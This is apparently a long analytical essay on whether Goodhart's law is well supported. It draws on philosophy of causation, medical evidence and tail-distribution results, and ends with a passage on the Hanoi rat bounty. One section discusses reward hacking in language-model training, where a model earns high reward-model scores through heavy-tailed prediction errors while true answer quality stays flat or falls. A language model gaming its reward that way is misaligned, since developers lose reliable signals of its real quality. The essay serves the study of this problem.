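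Even in these cases, the number people target is not quite what they want. A thermostat responds to the air around its sensor, so a lamp underneath it can leave the rest of the room cold. A smallpox campaign can count only the infections that somebody reports, and local officials could lower the count by not reporting some, as police officers did with complaints. The measures stay useful as long as whatever heats the sensor also heats the room and officials report most infections.

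Still, it is often easier to apply Davies's distinction in advance than to judge whether a proxy is "close enough". Eradicating smallpox means reducing infections to zero, so we can tell from the goal itself that infections are the right thing to count. With other goals, people can argue about what they agreed to pursue. When the Texarkana contractors had to defend teaching the test answers, they claimed that the agreed goal was to raise scores on that one test, which would mean that the target was the goal and nothing had gone wrong.

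Davies thinks "teaching to the test" describes the problem backwards, and the real failure is "not testing for the outcomes you want". Campbell, by contrast, believed that achievement tests could be good indicators under ordinary teaching but lost their value when scores became the aim. If he was right, a school cannot always solve the problem by choosing a better test, because teachers may learn to teach to that one too.

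The narrower law also has less evidence behind it. Davies treats Goodhart's law as only one part of a more general problem, gaming the system. Officers who hid complaints to improve their clearance rates were gaming the system, and so were the Texarkana contractors. If such cases count only as gaming, they no longer support the law, and the argument from separate discoveries is much weaker. The remaining evidence is mainly monetary relationships like those Goodhart started with.

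## The view that a mechanism is required

On this view, someone could accept every recorded failure, from police clearance rates to Soviet nail quotas, and still doubt that the next measure will fail, because the record shows only what has happened so far. Whether to expect more failures depends on what caused the earlier ones.

### Coincidence and experiment

In an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity makes it more credible that other pieces do, but finding that one man in a room is a third son doesn't make it more credible that the other men there are. In both cases, we observe that one thing of a certain kind has a certain property, so something else must explain why only the copper observation supports a generalisation.

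In some of Campbell's cases, such as police clearance rates, the people judged by a figure also controlled what went into it. Such cases don't show whether a figure collected by outsiders would fail too.

Goodman did not conclude that a generalisation needs a mechanism. He preferred "green" to "grue" because people had used "green" in many past predictions. His example shows that a generalisation needs support beyond its own instances, but an experiment might provide that support. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave oranges and lemons to two of twelve sailors with scurvy, and those two recovered best. This was some evidence that citrus worked against scurvy, although Lind did not know why.

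### Why a good record can mislead

A relationship can hold in every test and still be fragile. Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, gave the example of a car. Someone who drives it repeatedly on a flat, dry road may find an exact relationship between the pressure on the throttle and the car's top speed. The driver can use this relationship to hold a chosen speed, but it may fail if any working part changes. Haavelmo said that such a relationship has little "autonomy". The laws of friction and thermodynamics have much more, because they describe how one part of the car behaves whatever happens to the others.

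A relation's autonomy depends on which changes it would still hold under, including changes that have not happened and so are not part of its record. Testing the car again on the same road adds to the record but does not show what would happen if the engine developed a fault.

Haavelmo also distinguished between how much a factor could affect an outcome and how much it did in the observed data. For example, an equation for broad money fitted to data from the 1960s could not show how much competition for deposits would matter once the rules allowed it. Haavelmo made his argument more than thirty years before Lucas criticised using past relationships to predict the effects of new policies.

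Knowing a mechanism can improve predictions even though the relationships that make it up could also break. A mechanic who takes the properties of steel for granted can predict much more about a damaged car than someone with a table of throttle readings. Haavelmo accepted that autonomy is a matter of degree and that any set of relations might follow from a more basic set.

*Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (Woodward 2000) gives a more exact account of when a generalisation survives a change. An intervention on X, made to find out whether X affects Y, must change X, affect Y only through X if at all, and be uncorrelated with the other causes of Y. A generalisation relating X and Y is invariant if it would still hold under at least some interventions on those variables.

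His example is a barometer. Falling air pressure lowers the reading and brings on a storm, so low readings go with storms. If someone instead sets the dial to high or low at random and nails it in place, this does not affect the weather, and the correlation between readings and storms disappears.

Any generalisation will survive some changes. Woodward imagines that every coin in Bill Clinton's pocket on 8 January 1999 was a dime. This would have stayed true wherever Mars had been, but putting a penny in the pocket would not have turned it into a dime. Unrelated changes are therefore a poor test of a generalisation, which should be judged by whether it holds when someone changes the things it relates.

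The same test applies to Goodhart's law, where X is the pressure on a measure and Y is how well the measure tracks the goal. An education ministry would be intervening on X if it paid randomly chosen schools for their test scores. Woodward's account explains why such an experiment is better evidence than a list of cases, so it is useful both to those who treat the law as an observed regularity and to those who require a mechanism.

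### Taking the law somewhere new

The ministry's experiment is less useful to a health department that wants to know whether paying hospitals for shorter recorded waits will have the same effect. Even another scheme for schools may differ from the ministry's in ways that matter.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright works through a general form of the problem in *Causality, Invariance, and Policy* (2009). To adapt her formula to an invented example, suppose that half the pupils in a district pass a reading test, and that 80% of those who pass and 30% of those who fail become good readers as adults. Overall, 55% become good readers. If the pass rate rises to 70% and the 80% and 30% rates stay the same, the total will rise to 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30%, or 65%.

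But suppose the schools get the extra passes by leaking the answers to pupils who would otherwise have failed, and that these pupils are typical of those who fail. Their chance of becoming good readers is still 30%, so the share of all pupils who become good readers stays at 55%. Among pupils who pass, the share drops from 80% to about 66%. The original percentages were accurate, but they did not hold once the schools leaked the answers.

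Cartwright argues that the formula predicts correctly whenever the percentages hold steady, whether or not passing the test causes anyone to read well. If schools raise the pass rate by teaching reading better, the percentages may well hold, because this improves both the scores and the reading. The same measure can therefore stay reliable under one kind of pressure and become unreliable under another.

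Cartwright also denies that causal relationships are especially safe to rely on. Woodward's interventions resemble a controlled experiment, whereas real policies usually change several things at once, as the 1971 banking reform did. John Stuart Mill admitted that putting women in positions of authority might have bad results under the institutions of his day, but he expected this to change once women had the education and opportunity to develop their abilities. She concludes that prediction depends on invariance, which is "altogether too rare and too unpredictable to do much for us".

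This is a problem for mechanists as well as observers, because a known cause may not keep working in the same way. But people still need some basis for judging when a relationship will hold. In *Causal laws, policy predictions and the need for genuine powers*, Cartwright asks what guarantees invariance, and gives certain kinds of causal law a special role in the answer. The reading test makes this plausible. Someone who knows why scores and reading go together can say that better teaching will probably preserve the link and leaked answers will not, while someone who has only the percentages cannot tell the two policies apart.

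The philosopher Daniel Steel studied a similar problem in biology, where researchers want to know whether a result in animals also holds for humans. They can apply the result to humans if the two species are alike in the relevant ways. But it seems they could establish this only by already knowing how the cause works in humans, and then they would not need the animal study. Steel's solution, which Williamson (2019) discusses in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, is to trace the mechanism in the animal and then check the human mechanism at the stages where the two are most likely to differ.

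The International Agency for Research on Cancer has reasoned this way. It accepted that benzo[a]pyrene causes cancer in humans without relevant human studies, because it had strong evidence from animals and strong evidence that the mechanism in humans was similar. It did not conclude that d-limonene, which harms male rats, also harms humans, because the harm in rats involved a protein that only male rats have.

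The health department could proceed similarly. Suppose researchers found that test scores stopped tracking pupils' skills because teachers learned what the test would contain and taught only that. The health department could then check whether hospital staff can improve the recorded wait without treating anyone sooner. The surgical department with the six-month limit could do so by sending patients for reassessment, which restarts the recorded wait. If an outside body recorded the waits and nobody could restart them, staff could not do this, and the results from schools would give little reason to expect the same failure in hospitals.

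Finding a similar mechanism would still not show that the effect will occur, because something else might cancel it. Nikolai Anitschkow showed that dietary cholesterol causes atherosclerosis, a disease of the arteries, in rabbits, and that the same mechanism exists in humans. But rats and some other animals did not show the effect, perhaps because another process counteracted it, and humans might have had that process too. In a hospital, careful auditing could cancel the effect of an opportunity to cheat, so the department would need to know about both.

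Francesco Guala, whom Williamson quotes, argues that researchers can leave large parts of a mechanism unexplained if they have good reason to think those parts are alike in both places. So the health department can ignore how managers decide to cheat if it has reason to think that they respond to payment much as head teachers do.

### Two kinds of demand

Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, defended a more general requirement. As Williamson later put it, establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires establishing both a correlation and a mechanism that can account for it. The correlation alone could be due to chance, a third factor, or measuring so many outcomes that two of them were likely to correlate.

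The cancer agency's verdict on mobile phones illustrates this view. A large international study found that the heaviest users had higher rates of certain cancers, and a Swedish study had similar findings. But the evidence for a mechanism was weak, so the agency considered chance or bias the most likely explanation and did not treat the causal claim as established.

Evidence about mechanisms also led the agency to accept a claim, that aristolochic acid, a substance in some Chinese herbs, causes cancer. In 2002 the agency found too little evidence in humans to conclude that the acid itself was responsible. Some years later the human studies had hardly improved, but the evidence about how the acid acts had become strong, and the agency accepted the claim.

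Russo and Williamson were writing about medicine, where researchers can often examine the relevant parts in a laboratory. Their rule would be harder to apply to organisations, but it would explain why Andersen's comparison of targeted and untargeted monetary aggregates does not establish that targeting caused the differences he found.

A demand for a mechanism can mean that something must produce the pattern, or that people must know what that something is. Williamson says he requires only "the existence of a mechanism", not its details. The LessWrong commenter who thought the examples could not all point the same way by chance also claimed only that a mechanism exists.

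Strevens (2012), in *Ceteris Paribus Hedges*, explains how someone might rely on a mechanism without knowing what it is. One of his examples is the claim that printing money to pay a government's debts tends to raise inflation. He holds that the conditions under which this claim is true depend partly on the mechanism behind it, which the economist making the claim may not know. Similarly, "targeted measures tend to fail" could refer to whatever made earlier measures fail. But if they failed for different reasons, it is unclear which reason the sentence refers to.

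It is fairly easy to show that a mechanism exists with a good enough experiment. But a health department that wants to know whether a result from schools will hold in hospitals also has to know at least enough about what happened in the schools to compare the two. The main reason to know the mechanism is therefore to apply the law in new places. Explaining why an experiment came out as it did, or predicting the same result in similar schools next year, often requires knowing less.

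### Objections from medicine and social science

Doctors have often used treatments without knowing how they work. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and John Vane explained its main effect only in 1971. The philosopher Jeremy Howick cites aspirin, general anaesthesia and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease as evidence against Russo and Williamson. Broadbent (2011), in *Inferring causation in epidemiology*, finds a similar division among epidemiologists. Some accept a causal conclusion only once they have identified the mechanism, while others accept one without knowing the mechanism.

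Williamson replies that Howick's examples would refute a requirement to know the details of the mechanism, but he does not require that. If several large, careful trials agree, and researchers have ruled out bias, chance and other alternative explanations, the trials themselves show that some mechanism links the treatment to the recovery. He adds that trials alone rarely meet these conditions.

Even on this reply, Williamson argues, good evidence of correlation does not automatically satisfy the requirement, because other evidence can count against a mechanism. In 2001 Leonard Leibovici published a randomised trial of prayer for hospital patients with bloodstream infections. The group that received the prayer had shorter stays and fevers, but the patients had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996, and the prayer took place in 2000. Everything known about causes is evidence against a prayer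 shortening a stay that ended years earlier, so it is reasonable to reject the result even without finding a flaw in the trial.

The evidence for Goodhart's law is much weaker than the evidence for aspirin, because it usually consists of reported failures rather than a series of trials. Results also carry over from one case to another more easily in medicine, since patients' bodies are much more alike than a school and a bank are.

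A more worrying objection is that people can invent mechanisms too easily. For decades doctors advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, because babies lying on their backs might choke on vomit. The reasoning was plausible, but later studies linked sleeping on the front to cot death. Similarly, if teachers are paid for test scores, they might coach pupils for the test, so that the scores no longer reflect what pupils have learned, or they might teach harder, so that the scores remain a good guide. Someone who requires a mechanism could use one of these stories to explain any result afterwards.

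A mechanist can agree that a plausible story is not evidence. Williamson says mistakes of this kind support his position, because he requires both a correlation and a mechanism and wants researchers to examine the quality of the evidence for each. The two stories about teachers also predict different results. If teachers coach, scores should rise on the paid test but hardly at all on an unpaid test of the same skills, whereas scores should rise on both if they teach harder.

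However, testing a mechanism can take a long time. The cancer agency lowered its rating of DEHP, a chemical used to soften plastics, in 2000 because the process that caused liver tumours in rats and mice seemed irrelevant to humans. It raised the rating again in 2011, after researchers found that the chemical could also cause cancer in other ways, some of them relevant to humans. The lower rating had relied for eleven years on an incomplete account of the mechanism.

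The social theorist Jon Elster raises a different difficulty. He describes mechanisms as common, recognisable causal patterns that occur under conditions people generally do not know, or that have uncertain consequences. He writes that they "allow us to explain, but not to predict". For example, some children of alcoholics become heavy drinkers and others refuse to drink. Either outcome makes sense afterwards, but nobody can predict which will occur. If the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law are like this, a ministry could identify them and still not know which of its measures will fail.

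Persson (2012), in *Mechanistic explanation in social contexts*, finds a problem in Elster's definition. As people learn more about a case, they may know too much for an Elsterian mechanism to apply but too little to state a law. Suppose researchers discover that teachers coach mainly when they can guess the questions. Coaching then fits Elster's definition less well, because its conditions are partly known, but the researchers still can't state a law, because some teachers who can guess the questions don't coach. It would be odd if this discovery left the researchers with less of an explanation than before.

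The mechanist can therefore treat Elster's description as a report on how much social scientists know now, not as a permanent limit. Even partial knowledge helps, because a ministry that changes the questions unpredictably each year removes one condition for coaching. But Elster is probably right about many social mechanisms as currently understood. If people had to know those mechanisms before trusting the law, they would have no predictions, even where experience has been a fair guide.

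### Whether the law applies to itself

Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity" will tend to collapse once it is used for control. If his law is itself only an observed regularity, it seems to fall under this claim, so it too should tend to collapse when used that way. Further examples of failed measures would then support the law, but also give more reason to doubt that it will hold when used.

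Using the law for control means changing the pressure on a measure in order to change how well the measure works. The education ministry would be doing this if it paid schools for results on one test but not on a second, so that the second stayed informative. Someone who only predicts that a new target will fail does not change the pressure on any measure.

The plan could fail if head teachers guess that officials judge them by the unpaid test and start coaching pupils for that one as well. The unpaid test would then be as misleading as the paid one, and the difference the ministry relied on would be gone.

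The regularity could also disappear because people used it well. If every ministry avoided measures that were easy to manipulate, the remaining targets would seldom fail, and "most targets fail" would no longer be true. But the measures they avoided would still fail if anyone targeted them. In Woodward's terms, failure would be less frequent, but an intervention on those measures would have the same effect as before.

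Goodhart's law can be applied to itself without contradiction. Suppose that every regularity collapses when used for control, that the law is itself a regularity, and that someone uses it for control. Then the law collapses, which means that some other regularity survives being used for control. This shows only that a law that has no exceptions and covers itself is false if anyone has used it for control. Goodhart's "tend to" avoids even that conclusion, since the law could be one of its own exceptions.

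A more serious, practical worry is that if the ministry knew only that nine in ten regularities fail under control, it would have to give the regularity behind its own plan a nine in ten chance of failing too. An observer could answer this with evidence that policies based on Goodhart's law usually work, but none of the law's defenders has offered any.

A mechanist has another way to judge the plan. If scores lose their meaning because teachers coach for whatever affects their pay, the unpaid test should stay informative as long as it affects neither their pay nor anything else they care about. The ministry can check whether this is so. A regularity with a mechanism can still collapse, as the case of broad money shows, so the ministry has to know what keeps the unpaid test informative and whether relying on the test will change that.

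## The view that the law follows from probability

Very tall parents tend to have children who are tall, but shorter than their parents. A statistician can predict this from the imperfect correlation between parents' and children's heights, without knowing any genetics. If Goodhart's law follows from probability in the same way, nobody needs a survey of failed measures to support it, or an account of how teachers and bankers behave to explain it.

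### A default expectation

One commenter on *The reverse Goodhart problem* tried to repair the law by arguing that we should expect two quantities to be uncorrelated unless there is a good reason for them to be correlated. A powerful optimiser that pushes up the proxy will usually go far outside the conditions in which people observed the proxy and the goal together. The past correlation is not in itself a good reason to expect a correlation under the new conditions. By default, then, the correlation breaks and the goal falls back to its average.

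The commenter's main example was GDP and human flourishing. The two have been correlated in the economies we know, but an optimiser that maximised only GDP would create an economy unlike any of them. The commenter saw no reason for the correlation to hold there, so expected flourishing to rise with GDP at first and then decline.

The mass of an object and the number of protons and neutrons in it are different quantities. If someone tries to make the heaviest possible object by adding matter, both will rise together. This relationship comes from basic physics, which applies far beyond the objects anyone has weighed, so it holds even under strong optimisation. A powerful enough optimiser could make a black hole, and the relationship would then fail. But no amount of optimisation would make an object's inertial mass differ from its gravitational mass.

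The default also doesn't apply to Armstrong's mirrored goal, 2U − V, because its definition includes the proxy. The commenter was less sure about using the welfare of the worst-off person as a proxy for average welfare. If the lowest welfare rises without limit, the average must too, but the effect of smaller increases depends on the details.

This is a sensible rule for someone who knows only that two things have been correlated, but it supports decoupling much better than reversal. If GDP and flourishing are uncorrelated in unfamiliar economies, we can't predict flourishing from a further rise in GDP, but the lack of correlation doesn't determine how much flourishing there will be. If flourishing is 7 out of 10 today and would average 8 across the economies the optimiser might create, people would be better off on average even if the correlation vanished.

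To predict a fall, the commenter has to assume that the average in unfamiliar conditions is lower than the level people have already reached. Armstrong's suggestion, the fragility of value, would make that plausible. But the fragility of value is a fact about people and doesn't follow from probability alone.

The argument also depends heavily on what counts as "good reason". We trust the link between mass and particle count because we know that particles have mass. Income buys food and medicine, so we also have some reason to expect the correlation with GDP to extend a little beyond the economies we have seen. The default is therefore a rule for people who don't know the mechanism, and anyone who does know it should use that knowledge instead.

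### Selecting on error

A different argument from probability works even if nobody leaves the familiar range. Suppose a university wants the applicants with the most ability, V, but admits them by their score on a test, U. The score is ability plus an error due to luck, X, so U = V + X. Let V and X be independent, meaning that neither gives any information about the other, and let both have a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1).

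V and X have the same distribution and enter the score in the same way, so each accounts for half of it on average. An applicant who scores u therefore has an expected ability of u/2, which is 2 for a score of 4 and 3 for a score of 6.

The top 1% of applicants by score have an average ability of about 1.9, compared with about 2.7 for the top 1% by ability. The shortfall arises because the high scorers were partly lucky, and their luck won't help them once they arrive. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the regressional form of Goodhart's law. It probably also affected central banks that chose a monetary aggregate because it had the steadiest record.

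Armstrong's assumption of symmetrical errors doesn't rule this out, because he applied it to each action separately, however high its score. In the admissions example, errors are symmetrical among all the applicants, but the high scorers were luckier on average than the rest.

Yet expected ability never stops rising with the test score, let alone falls. If the university becomes ten times as selective and takes the top 0.1%, the average ability of those admitted rises from 1.9 to 2.4. A less accurate test would only make the gains smaller. If luck had a standard deviation of 2, expected ability would be u/5, so each extra point on the test would still add a fifth of a point.

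John Wentworth looked for a model in which optimising something close to the goal is worse than not optimising at all, and writes in *Constructing Goodhart* that "absent some much more substantive assumptions, there is no Goodhart effect". He quotes John Maxwell, who pointed out that if a proxy is the goal plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, one should maximise it as hard as possible. The highest-scoring options will tend to have a lot of both the noise and the goal. Wentworth then looked for the missing assumptions in the causes that connect a factory's inputs to the value of its output, while other researchers looked for them in the noise.

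### The shape of the errors

The tails of a normal distribution thin out very quickly. Of the values at least 4 standard deviations above the average, fewer than 1% are at least 5 above it. Extremely lucky applicants are so rare that the highest scorers mostly have a good deal of both ability and luck.

With heavy tails, one enormous value is more likely than two fairly large ones. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, by Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, considers the case where ability and luck have the same heavy-tailed distribution. Each still accounts for half of a high score on average, but a typical high scorer is equally likely to have almost all ability or almost all luck. If luck has the heavier tail, luck becomes the more likely explanation as the required score rises.

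El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out several cases of this model in which the goal and the error are independent. In two of them, the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error follows either an exponential distribution or a power law, which has a much heavier tail. The table applies their model to the university and adds a normal error for comparison. All three errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the power law has a density proportional to x to the power −3.5. The figures are the average ability of admitted applicants, which would be 0.5 if people were admitted at random.

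| Share admitted | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| 0.001% | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.53 |

Stricter selection keeps helping when errors are normal, but when they are exponential it stops helping at about the top 10%, which is a case of decoupling. At that point the pass mark is above 1, so even the ablest applicants need some luck. Under an exponential distribution, the chance of a further 0.1 of luck is the same however lucky an applicant has already been. Raising the pass mark therefore cuts everyone's chances in the same proportion, and the mix of abilities among those who pass doesn't change.

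Under the power law, the average ability of those who pass peaks when around the top 7 or 8% pass, then drops back towards 0.5 as the pass mark rises, which is reversal. If the pass mark is 10, the ablest applicant needs an error of 9 to pass and the weakest needs an error of 10. Errors of 10 are not much rarer than errors of 9, so the weakest applicant is almost as likely to pass as the ablest.

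El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the exponential case "weak" Goodhart and the power-law case "strong". They also describe a very weak form when both the goal and the error are normal, because the correlation between the goal and the measure among the selected options slowly falls to zero. But this correlation is a poor guide to decoupling, because it falls as the selected scores bunch closer together, even though each extra point on the test still brings as much expected ability as before.

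Majka and El-Mhamdi, whose later definitions don't require independence, call such a case "benign" because the goal still reaches its maximum. They call a case "weak" if the average goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and "strong" only if the goal falls to its minimum. The power-law column would therefore be strong by the 2024 definition and weak by the 2025 one.

When the goal has a heavy tail too, the result depends on which tail is heavier. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if both follow power laws and the goal's tail is heavier, the proxy tracks the goal very well at the extreme. If the error's tail is heavier, the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected options turns negative. This can require very strict selection, about one option in four million in one of their illustrations.

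They also offer a rule of thumb for errors with heavy tails. If the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9, one shouldn't select more narrowly than the top 49%, and selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. This looks too strict as a general rule. The correlation in the power-law column is about 0.94, so under the rule the university would stop at the top 35%, yet being more selective keeps getting it better students until about the top 7 or 8%.

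In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove more general results about selecting every option whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. They too assume that the goal and the error are independent, and that the goal has a finite average. If the error's tail thins faster than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the expected value of the goal among the selected options rises without limit as the threshold does.

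Their result for failure has two further conditions. The error has to be subexponential, which is slightly stronger than having a heavy tail and means roughly that when two errors add up to something huge, it is nearly always because one of them is huge. The goal's tail also has to be lighter than the error's by more than a factor proportional to the threshold. Under these conditions, the expected value of the goal is the same as it would be with no selection.

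Thomas and Kwa had called this outcome "catastrophic", and a commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected that ending up no better off than if you hadn't optimised "isn't very bad; it's where we started from". The commenter also worried that an AI company might take the theorem as proof that optimisation can do no harm. One of the two replied that they had borrowed the word from "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model that loses one skill while learning another, and that the starting point can itself be bad. If the options are all the things a very capable machine might do, a random one could be a disaster.

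The commenter was right about what the theorem says. As long as the error is independent of the goal, selecting for a high score can't leave the expected value of the goal below its unselected average. Applicants with more ability need less luck to pass and are as likely to be lucky as anyone else, so they are always at least as likely to pass as less able applicants. Independent errors can produce a reversal in which the goal loses all its earlier gains, but they can't explain why the surgical department's extra clinics leave patients worse off than if it had ignored the waiting-time figure.

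### When the error depends on the goal

That kind of harm can arise in this model only if the error is related to the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the harm can then be unlimited. In their example, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, so the proxy looks equally trustworthy everywhere. But the worse an option is, the heavier the tail of its error. The most extreme scores therefore go to terrible options, and the expected goal falls without limit as the threshold rises. They constructed the example to show that this can happen, so it isn't evidence of how often it does.

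Dependence can also cause a failure that would not occur if ability and luck were independent. Suppose ability again follows a standard normal distribution, and luck is normal with a standard deviation of 2. If they are independent, expected ability rises without limit as the score rises. Now suppose the test becomes perfectly accurate for everyone whose ability is above 1 or below −1, and stays as noisy as before for everyone in between. This is a better test, but the very highest scores now go to mediocre applicants who were lucky, because a score of 10 that reflects true ability is far rarer than one produced by luck.

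Kwa and colleagues, who give this example, say that expected ability tends to 0 as the pass mark rises, but it tends to 1. Among the mediocre applicants, the more able need slightly less luck to pass, and this advantage grows with the pass mark. Their point still holds, because expected ability no longer rises without limit. In the original version, strict selection worked only because able applicants were as likely as anyone else to have their scores inflated.

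Several readers of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* thought independence was unrealistic. One pointed out that smiling faces are normally a good sign of happy humans, but not in a world full of smiling dummies, which nobody would describe as happiness plus a bit of random noise. A commenter on *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* similarly objected to writing the proxy as the goal plus an error, because this suggests that the proxy always contains some of the goal, when a badly chosen proxy may contain none.

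The equation is true by definition, because the error is whatever is left when we subtract the goal from the proxy. The problem is the added assumption that the error is independent of the goal. This assumption fails in the world of dummies, where the number of smiles has nothing to do with happiness. For any given number of smiles, less happiness means a larger error, so the error and the goal are negatively correlated.

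For the same reason, the tail theorems can't prove the default-expectation argument. Under that argument, the proxy is unrelated to the goal outside the familiar range, whereas the theorems require the error to be unrelated to the goal. If the goal varies at all, these can't both be true. Anyone persuaded by the default argument should therefore expect the theorems' main assumption to fail in exactly the cases that argument covers.

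The follow-up post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* describes the independence assumption as probably the weakest part of the earlier work, and its results do not require it. They concern a common way of training language models, in which developers first train a reward model to predict how people will rate an answer, and then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Developers also penalise the language model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, hoping to keep it where the predictions are accurate.

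This protection can fail if the prediction errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose a language model answers as before 999 times in 1,000, and the other time gives an answer that the reward model overrates by 10,000 points. Its average reward rises by about 10. With a heavy tail, such overrated answers are not especially rare, so the penalty for producing them slightly more often is small. If the goal has a light tail, the reward can therefore rise without limit while the goal stays at its starting level. If the goal also has a heavy tail, the results guarantee nothing. They show that such behaviour would score well, but training might still lead to something better.

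### Which errors occur

Applying the theorems still requires evidence. Researchers have to find out how heavy the tails of a proxy's errors are and whether the errors depend on the goal, rather than how often proxies fail. They also have to find out how hard people or machines are selecting, because a heavy tail may not matter until the selection is extreme.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that for strongly optimised AI systems the strong form of failure "plausibly represents the default", because the conditions for anything better are narrow. But a condition can be mathematically narrow, in that it excludes most of the possibilities, and still often hold in practice. Normal distributions are a tiny fraction of all possible distributions, yet errors are often close to normal because they are often the sum of many small, unrelated influences.

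Kwa and colleagues collected the scores that Starling 7B-alpha, a medium-sized reward model, gave to 16,000 pieces of text written by another language model. The scores were roughly normal. A computer search for text with an extreme score reached only about 2.2, compared with an ordinary average of 0.3. Scores for random strings of text were harder to interpret, but overall the results suggested light tails. This evidence is indirect because the theorems are about errors, which nobody could observe separately, but light-tailed scores would be unusual if the errors had heavy tails.

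If the errors in the reward are light-tailed and independent of quality, pushing the reward up should keep improving the answers. Yet experiments by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that with small reward models the true quality eventually went down. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depended on quality. They also allow that a better search might have found a heavy tail, or that their reward models might have differed from those in the earlier study. If their preferred explanation is right, someone who had measured only the tails would have predicted the wrong result.

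There is less evidence about measures used in society. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that heavy-tailed errors are common where a measure feeds back into what it measures, as when a website's video recommendations change what its users want to watch. They simulated a simple recommendation system whose designers underestimate how addictive it is. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with users' real satisfaction. But the version that did best on the measure scored only 986 for satisfaction, while the highest satisfaction score was over 56,000. They say that such a simple simulation is not compelling evidence about real systems. The gap between these scores also doesn't show that users would have been better off with a version picked at random.

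A measure's past record is little help in learning about its tail. In the first row of the admissions table, the three kinds of error give almost the same result. A university that had always admitted the top 10% would have little chance of using its students' later performance to tell which kind of error it faced, and would discover the difference only by becoming much more selective. Haavelmo's driver, who had tried the throttle only on a flat, dry road, had the same problem.

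Knowing how the errors arise is more useful. If a test has a hundred separately marked questions worth one point each, luck can add at most a hundred points, so no applicant can have an enormous error. If applicants can buy the answers, the error can be as large as the whole test. It will also be largest for those who know least, so it is no longer independent of ability.

This knowledge can also keep people from trusting a fix that only delays the problem. One reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* suggested averaging many independent evaluations to get rid of heavy tails, but conceded that real independence would be very hard to achieve. Even if the evaluations were independent, averaging ten scores with the power-law errors in the table would make an extreme average error only about 32 times rarer. The far tail would keep its shape, so a university that kept raising its pass mark would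 see the same reversal later.

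## Whether the familiar examples are a fair sample

Newspapers report plane crashes but not safe landings. Someone who knew about aviation only from the news would find that every flight on record had ended badly. They could correctly conclude that this was not a coincidence, and each crash did have a cause, but it would be a mistake to infer that planes usually crash.

The LessWrong commenter who thought Goodhart's law must have a mechanism may have made a similar mistake. Twenty failures out of twenty are a one-in-a-million event only if the twenty are a fair sample of the proxies people use.

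### How to get a list of nothing but failures

Suppose that only 10% of proxies fail under pressure, and that people retell half of the failures, because failures make good stories, but only 1 in 2,000 of the successes. Out of 100,000 proxies, 10,000 fail, and people retell 5,000 of those failures. The other 90,000 work, and people retell 45 of those successes. About 99% of the retold stories are therefore about failures, and someone who hears twenty of them at random has about an 84% chance of hearing only failures. If people retold successes as readily as failures, that chance would be 1 in 10^20.

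These figures are invented, and the result depends on how much people prefer to retell failures.

| How much likelier people are to retell a failure | Chance of twenty failures if 10% of proxies fail | Chance of twenty failures if 90% fail |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 1 in 10^20 | 12% |
| 10 times | 1 in 380,000 | 80% |
| 100 times | 18% | 98% |
| 1,000 times | 84% | 99.8% |

A mild preference for retelling failures is not enough to explain why the familiar examples are all failures. If people are ten times as likely to retell a failure as a success, a list of twenty failures is still strong evidence that more than 10% of proxies fail, but if they are a thousand times as likely, the list is almost no evidence. Someone who began by thinking failure rates of 10% and 90% equally probable should then end up only about 54% confident in the 90% rate.

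Nobody has measured how strongly people prefer to report failures over successes. A preference of a thousand to one could be realistic, since most proxies that work attract no attention, and few people would write about a thermostat that kept a room warm. Defenders of the law can also discount the successes that are reported. The commenter who saw no counterexamples, for example, had set aside *Moneyball* because on-base percentage was close enough to the goal. But *Moneyball* was a bestseller, and companies like to publicise targets they think have worked, so the preference may be much weaker in some fields.

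Selection can therefore explain why the examples are all failures, even if there is no general law. Each failure still had a cause, such as banks bidding for deposits or police officers not recording complaints. But these causes may have little in common, and most proxies may not be exposed to any of them. Selection does not show that the law is false either, because the list would look much the same if 90% of proxies failed. We can only find out how often proxies fail if we also count the ones that succeed.

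The calculation also assumes that every failure people retell really happened. If people pass on stories because they are neat or funny, some of the stories may be untrue.

### Where the stock stories come from

The historian Michael Vann published the story of the Hanoi rats in 2003 in *Of Rats, Rice, and Race*. He told Gilbert (2018), in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*, that he found it in the French colonial archives, in a file on the destruction of animals in the city. The file held more than a hundred sheets of daily totals of rats killed between about March and July 1902. The totals rose from 500 on the first day to more than 20,000. The peak may have been 21 June, for which Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre* gives 20,112.

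French officials feared that rats would bring plague from China, so they offered the equivalent of about a penny for each rat killed. They asked for only the tails, because they did not want thousands of dead rats at city hall. About three months later, they discovered live rats without tails just outside the city. Investigators found that villagers were farming rats, and officials later uncovered a trade in rats from all over northern Vietnam.

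The sheets show only how many rats people killed, and the file contained little about the policy. Vann spent about six years piecing together the rest from other archives, memoirs and medical records. Saigoneer describes the paper trail as disorganised and incomplete, and the reports of farming probably came from colonial officials accusing the people they ruled. Still, the case is documented, and it is an example of decoupling, since a tail from a farmed rat did nothing to rid Hanoi of rats. It is unclear whether it is also an example of reversal, because in the interview Vann gives no count of living rats before and after the bounty.

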